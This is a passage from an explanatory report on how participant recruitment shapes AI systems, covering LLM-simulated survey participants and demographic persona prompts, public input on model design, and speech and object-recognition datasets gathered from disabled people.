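
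### Prompted models instead of people

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers simulate participants with a model. The simplest way is to describe a person in the prompt, such as "a Black woman with a college degree", and treat the model's answers as that person's.

Kirk and colleagues repeated their whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave the model the person's demographic details, description of their values and written wishes for how AI should behave. The wishes were two years old, but this was probably not a serious problem, because 92% of the real participants said theirs still applied.

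When the simulated participants held their own conversations, their average ranking of the four chatbots matched that of the real participants. But they picked the same favourite as the person they were playing only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Real participants were not perfectly consistent either, as two measures of a person's preferences in the same session agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

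The simulated participants also differed from real ones in how they ranked the chatbots and what they discussed. They ranked the chatbot shown first as the best 45% of the time and the one shown last 7% of the time, compared with 24% and 29% for real participants. They chose safe topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while real participants brought up abortion, immigration and the war between Israel and the Palestinians. A developer could use the simulation to find out which of four chatbots is most popular, but would miss many of the subjects that people want to discuss.

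Simulated groups can also give inaccurate judgements. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 open models how polite, intimate or offensive a text was, first without a demographic description in the prompt and then with one. They compared the answers with 43,402 judgements from 971 real annotators. For each text, they compared the full spread of a group's ratings, not just the average. In one example, four men and four women gave a comment about abortion laws the same average rating for offensiveness. The men all chose the two ratings around the average, while two women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive.

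Without a description of the annotator, the models' answers best matched those of white and college-educated annotators. Adding a description improved the match for models trained only to continue text. When told to answer as a member of a particular group, models also trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, moved closer to white annotators and men but further from Black and Asian annotators and women.

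The harm was greatest for offensiveness ratings. Telling these models to answer as a Black annotator reduced their match with real Black annotators by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is like moving 30% of a model's answers one step in the wrong direction on the five-point scale. For Black women, the match fell by 0.087.

Comparing average ratings, again on a scale from 0 to 1, helps to explain this.

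| Group and task | How far real annotators were from the overall average | How far the prompt moved the instruction-following models |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| White annotators, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Black annotators found the texts more offensive than average, but models prompted to rate as Black annotators exaggerated the difference. The models also overstated how offensive women found the texts, since women's actual ratings were almost exactly average. When prompted to rate politeness as Asian annotators, the models shifted their ratings in the wrong direction. Occhipinti and colleagues argue that such prompts produce a stereotype of the group instead of its judgements, and they warn against using them as a substitute for recruiting annotators.

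The real annotators' ratings are also relevant to the dispute about averages. In this data, how offensive people found a text differed by race but hardly by gender.

The study covers three tasks in English, and each text had only about six ratings, so the estimates for small groups are rough. Newer models may do better than the ones in these two experiments. But among the models Occhipinti and colleagues tested, larger ones were no better at taking on a group's view, so size alone may not be enough.

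Even if simulations improved, developers would need real people to check them. Without Black women's own ratings, nobody would have known that the prompt for Black women made the models less accurate. Such a check is most likely to be missing for the groups that recruiters find hardest to reach. Participants in PRISM-X also rated systems that asked for their preferences as more acceptable (74 out of 100) than systems that inferred them from things like demographics or chat history (53).

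### Letting the public limit the choices

Raters in all these experiments supplied judgements, while the researchers decided how to build the models. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, asked the public about how to build a model. Their example was a model that predicts whether an American on a low income has public health insurance. An official might use it to decide where to run an information campaign, so a wrong prediction could mean that someone without insurance never hears about the help available.

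The researchers explained eight decisions in everyday language. Four concerned the model, including whether to leave racial groups out of the data, whether to use race and sex in the predictions, and whether to choose a simple or a complex model. The other four concerned how to test it. The first four decisions allowed 16,352 different models, each of which could go through 48 different tests, and the researchers ran all 784,896 combinations.

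They recruited people mainly through a website for music experiments, using a game in which players guessed whether a song was AI-generated. They used answers from 517 participants around the world, with Western countries over-represented. For each decision, fewer than 10% said they did not understand it, although many skipped questions or preferred not to answer.

About half of the participants chose to keep all racial groups in the data. This decision reduces the number of possible models from 16,352 to 32. Keeping every group is also better than much professional practice. Simson and colleagues cite a review of 59 studies that used a well-known criminal justice dataset, 38 of which left out some racial groups. The model that participants favoured most came close to the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness.

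Participants split almost evenly between two meanings of fairness, so the researchers kept both. Under one, a model is fair if it finds the same proportion of insured people in every racial group. Under the other, it is fair if its predictions that someone is insured are equally reliable for every group. The second most popular choice about the data was to use only records from white people. Simson and colleagues think the wording of the introduction may have encouraged this.

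Recruitment affected the answers to some extent. Participants were more likely to keep a racial group in the data if they belonged to it, though most people kept most groups. Half wanted to keep everyone, but with a different mix of participants that share might have been a clear majority or a minority. The participants were visitors to a music website, and the study did not specifically recruit the low-income Americans whom such a model would affect.

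The researchers suggest that the public could rule out unacceptable options and leave developers to choose among the rest. In the housing example, applicants could forbid the office to use records of late rent, and the developers could look for the most accurate model that doesn't use those records. This would give applicants more control than labelling old files would, because the developers could not outvote them or average their objection away. It would work only if the office had to obey the ban.

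Simson and colleagues made no such commitment, since their system was hypothetical. They describe the exercise as mostly consulting and including people. They chose the eight decisions and wrote the options, although participants could suggest others. Someone who thought officials should not predict people's insurance at all could say so only in a comment box.

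## Effects on how well models work for different people

Raters in the preference feedback experiments could disagree about which answer was better without either side being wrong. Other tasks have an answer that is correct regardless of anyone's values, such as transcribing "set an alarm", which a phone might get wrong by writing "sell a lamp". Recruitment can still matter for these tasks, because a model may make fewer mistakes for a group once it has been trained on that group's voices or pictures.

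### Counting a speech recogniser's mistakes

The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which compares the text a system produces with the words the person spoke:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks "how do you spell exercise". A system that writes "how do you feel exercise" gets one of the five words wrong, so its error rate is 20%. A system that writes "how to spell exercise" gets one word wrong and leaves one out, for an error rate of 40%, although most readers would find its version easier to understand. The rate can pass 100% if a system adds many words that nobody said.

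Someone also has to decide whether the correct text includes a speaker's stutters and false starts. Zheng and colleagues prepared both versions and counted whichever gave the lower error rate.

### Recruiting people with speech disabilities

The Speech Accessibility Project collects speech that recognition software often gets wrong. The University of Illinois runs it with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The project has recruited adults with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or ALS (a disease that gradually takes away muscle control), and people who have had a stroke. According to the project's *Frequently asked questions*, participants receive $180 in Amazon vouchers for 600 recordings, and a caregiver who helps can receive up to $90. Residents of Illinois, Texas and Washington cannot take part because of state privacy laws.

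At first, many people did not know or trust the Speech Accessibility Project, and some had bad memories of earlier research. The team therefore recruited through nearly 15 organisations that already served these groups. As this phase was ending, the project reported that the organisations had put it in touch with 4,500 people and enrolled nearly 2,000 of them (Speech Accessibility Project, 2025). That is about 44%, far above the 2–5% who accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly, but the organisations had already picked out likely participants.

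*Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that 746 people with Parkinson's had registered for the project by October 2023. Speech pathologists judged that 463 of them had speech within the normal range and did not accept them.

Participants in the Speech Accessibility Project record at home on their own devices. They read commands for digital assistants and sentences from novels, and answer questions such as how to change a tyre. Mentors ask them to speak as they would on the couch with their family, because people tend to speak more clearly to a computer. The current collection holds 1,090 hours of speech from about 1,130 people, according to the project's *Conduct research through the project*.

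Few of the early recordings were very hard to understand. Pathologists rated 76% of the sampled recordings from people with Parkinson's as normally intelligible and 1.5% as severely impaired, although every speaker had some impairment, such as a flat or breathy voice. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in the data for the project's 2025 competition. The pay may contribute to the imbalance, since someone who needs a minute for each sentence does much more work for the same $180.

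### What training on their speech changed

Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues compared two versions of the same speech recognition model. The first, which its developers had trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, had an error rate of 3.4% for typical speakers and 36.3% for people with Parkinson's. The researchers fine-tuned the second on only 151 hours of speech from people with Parkinson's. Its error rate for people with Parkinson's was 23.7%, about a third lower, when tested on speakers and sentences that were not in its training data.

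Some of this improvement may come from the kind of sentences used in training rather than the voices. On sentences from novels, which resemble audiobooks, the audiobook version had an error rate of 25.4%. The Parkinson's version did only slightly better, at 24.0%, though the comparison is rough because its figure covers only the sentences that were new to it, while the audiobook version's covers all of them. The gap was much larger when people answered questions in their own words, with error rates of 37.0% for the audiobook version and 23.1% for the Parkinson's version. Isolating the effect of the voices would require a third version, trained on the same prompts read by people without Parkinson's.

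For the 2025 competition, the project drew on a collection of about 415 hours of recordings from 524 people. It gave teams recordings of some speakers and kept others back for testing. Of the public models the organisers tried without fine-tuning, OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 did best, with a word error rate of 17.8% on the final test. The winning team fine-tuned another public model and reached 8.1%. Ten of the 22 teams failed to beat Whisper's rate, even though they had the recordings.

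Most of the competition's speech dated from months when the project was recruiting only people with Parkinson's, who supplied 73% of the training hours. But the five best systems reduced the error rate more for people with ALS, from 16.9% to an average of 7.4%, than for people with Parkinson's, from 17.1% to 10.1%. Zheng and colleagues suggest this may be because the ALS speakers in the test varied less. Still, speech from one group can probably improve a model's accuracy for another, so recruiters may not need equal numbers from each.

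A second competition, in 2026, used a larger collection with a better balance of conditions. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes an entry with a word error rate of 11.7% on the first hidden test, compared with 21.5% for the organisers' baseline. These figures are not comparable with those from 2025 because the speakers and scoring rules changed.

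Nguyen and colleagues also examined which speakers benefited from fine-tuning. They grouped 124 speakers by how many errors Whisper made on their speech, then measured how fine-tuning changed a different model, Parakeet, for each group. The figures below are character error rates, which count wrong letters instead of wrong words, on sentences that were not in the training data.

| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Speakers | Parakeet before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Errors removed |
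|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Recognition improved most for the people recognisers had worked worst for, but the model still got nearly a third of their characters wrong. The improvement for the group recognisers had worked best for was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

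### Blind people film their own belongings

A teachable object recogniser lets a blind person film their own keys or white cane a few times, and then looks for that object. A general recogniser may find a set of keys but cannot tell whose they are. In *ORBIT*, Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) built a collection of videos for training and testing teachable recognisers, all filmed by people who are blind or have low vision.

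*Disability-first Dataset Creation* (Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues, 2021) describes a first round of data collection in Britain that recruited blind and low-vision people through social media, personal contacts, a charity and a college for blind students. The team offered £50 in vouchers and hoped for 100 participants, but only 48 sent videos, most of them older, tech-savvy people who already used AI apps. Another 64 showed interest and then dropped out, 43 of them after receiving the long instructions. For the second round, the team simplified the task, recruited worldwide and replaced the vouchers with a £25 donation to charity.

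The final collection has 3,822 videos of 486 objects from 77 people. In these videos, a hand may cover the object, the picture may be blurred, or the object may move out of view, whereas most image collections show well-lit objects in the middle of the picture. Participants also filmed things that sighted people seldom photograph, such as Braille readers, guide dog harnesses and a device that beeps when a cup is full.

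Massiceti and colleagues trained four kinds of model on ORBIT videos from some of the participants and tested them on videos from 17 others. When an object stood alone, the models identified it correctly in 65–71% of video frames. When they were trained instead on a large mixture of existing image collections, the figure was 43–61%, a drop of 6 to 28 percentage points depending on the model.

This is good evidence that suitable training data helps, but the existing collections differed in who held the camera and also contained still images and other kinds of object. A fairer test would have been to ask sighted people to film the same belongings with the same app.

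When an object was among others, as on a crowded table, even the models trained on ORBIT were right in only 50–54% of frames, and one model's accuracy fell to about 25% for some people. Those scores are a poor guide to what is possible now, because the models were small and the researchers shrank each frame to 84 by 84 pixels to save memory. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) uses 1,069 ORBIT video clips, sorted into 92 groups of objects, to test general models that handle both images and text. Recognising a wallet is a different task from finding one person's wallet, so results on the newer test cannot show how far the 2021 scores have improved.

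The original participants came mainly from Britain and Canada. *The ORBIT India Dataset* (India, Grayson and colleagues, 2026) recruited 12 blind or low-vision people in India through email lists and WhatsApp groups. Their videos show bangles, steel drinking glasses and a rolling pin labelled "belan", among other objects. Eleven of the 12 lived in large cities and ten had degrees, so the collection probably misses much of what poorer or rural households own. For taking part, they could choose either about £5 or six months' use of the app's finding feature. The study did not train a model on the videos, so their effect on accuracy is unknown.

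### Who is in the test

Recruitment also determines which failures developers can see. If a share p of the words in a test come from people with Parkinson's, a recogniser's average error rate is

(1 − p) × error rate for typical speakers + p × error rate for people with Parkinson's

Suppose a company is choosing between two speech recognisers. Recogniser A has the error rates that Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues measured for the audiobook version, and recogniser B is invented.

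| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical speakers | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| People with Parkinson's | 36.3% | 45.0% |
| Average if people with Parkinson's supply none of the test | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Average if they supply 1% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Average if they supply half | 19.9% | 24.1% |

If the test included few or no people with Parkinson's, the company would choose B and believe it had improved its product. B gets almost half of one group's words wrong, even though its average error rate is only 3.6%. Reporting each group's error rate separately would reveal this, if the test included enough people from each group.

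The final test of the 2025 speech competition had 50 speakers, and so few of them had Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or a past stroke that Zheng and colleagues gave no separate results for these conditions. The mix of speakers also affects the overall score. Nguyen and colleagues' system had a character error rate of 6.1% on a panel of 41 people, but the rate rose to 6.8% when they reweighted the panel to match the mix of medical conditions in the hidden tests.

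A test can miss a model's worst failures even if everyone in it has the same condition. In Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues' test of 42 people with Parkinson's, the fine-tuned model still had error rates of 67% and 93% for two people. If about one in 21 people with Parkinson's has speech like theirs, a random sample of ten would include no one like them 61% of the time. With a sample of 50, that chance falls to 9%.

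Testing a model on sentences that appeared in its training data can also hide failures. The fine-tuned model's error rate was 5.2% on sentences that other people had read in the training data, compared with 23.7% on new ones. A company that tested only commands from the training data might conclude that it had almost solved the problem.

ORBIT's benchmark also leaves out some difficult cases. In the first round, participants filmed some videos by panning the camera across a scene. A model identified objects correctly 27% of the time in these videos, compared with 46% when people started close to the object and drew the phone back. The team dropped panning because the object was out of view for much of each video, and sighted helpers would have had to mark the frames that showed it. But a person searching for lost keys may need to pan, because they do not know where to hold the phone. The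 benchmark also excludes 20 of the 97 people who sent videos, because they had not recorded enough video of any object. Some may have been busy, but others may have found filming difficult, and the benchmark does not measure how well a recogniser would work for them.

### Would a larger general model do as well?

Targeted recruitment is slow and general models keep improving, so a company might prefer to wait, and some evidence supports that choice. Increasing the audiobook training from 100 to 960 hours reduced the error rate for people with Parkinson's from 42.5% to 36.3%, without any recordings from them. Whisper large-v2, which was trained on 680,000 hours of general audio, had an error rate of 17.8% in the 2025 competition, lower than those of ten teams.

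Newer general models are not always better for these speakers. Whisper large-v3, the successor to large-v2, had an error rate of 22.8% on the same test. In Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 comparison on the panel of 41 people, Whisper large-v3 and Parakeet had character error rates of 12.7% and 12.2% without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Parakeet on the project's recordings halved its errors.

The gap can be much wider for one person. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) describes a speaker for whom a general model was useless, with word error rates above 100%. Fine-tuning Whisper on 1.4 hours of that person's speech reduced the rate to 15.8%, and using all the collected recordings reduced it to 9.7%. This is a single case, but general training had clearly not prepared the model for that person's voice.

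These comparisons use public models, and the large companies' newest systems may do better. But the five companies that support the Speech Accessibility Project receive its recordings and have committed to using them in their products. If their general recognisers start to work for people with cerebral palsy, recruitment may be part of the reason. General models may eventually need no special training data for these groups, but developers would have to recruit people from those groups to find out. *VIABench* (2026) tests visual assistants this way, using videos that visually impaired people recorded.

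### Better accuracy without design control

The people who recorded their speech helped make recognisers more accurate for others like them, but this gave them little control over the design. Disability organisations and focus groups helped write the prompts, and partner organisations advised on the recording process. The consent form allows both commercial and non-commercial use. Participants can withdraw, and researchers must then leave their recordings out of future experiments. The terms that Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues list do not include a right to accept one use and refuse another, or a say in what the companies build.

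One team in the 2025 competition came from Callyope, a French company that analyses patients' speech to monitor mental health and cognitive symptoms. Its representative, Rachid Riad, told the Speech Accessibility Project (2025) that the recordings had also improved recognition on the company's own data, in several languages and for various conditions. Some participants would be delighted by this use of their recordings, but others may have only wanted phones to understand them.

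ORBIT's participants influenced how the team collected data. When many struggled to film ten objects, the team asked for five, after checking that this would lower the model's accuracy by only about five percentage points. But the researchers made that decision and released the videos for anyone to use. In Masakhane, by contrast, the people who supplied translations could also choose which models to build.

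Many participants may be content with this arrangement, since a person with ALS can want a working voice assistant without wanting to help run the company that makes it. Control matters more when participants object to a use of their recordings. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes a system that runs fine-tuning and recognition on hardware the user controls, so the recordings never leave their devices. This gives the user control over the data, but it also means the recordings don't benefit other people with similar speech.
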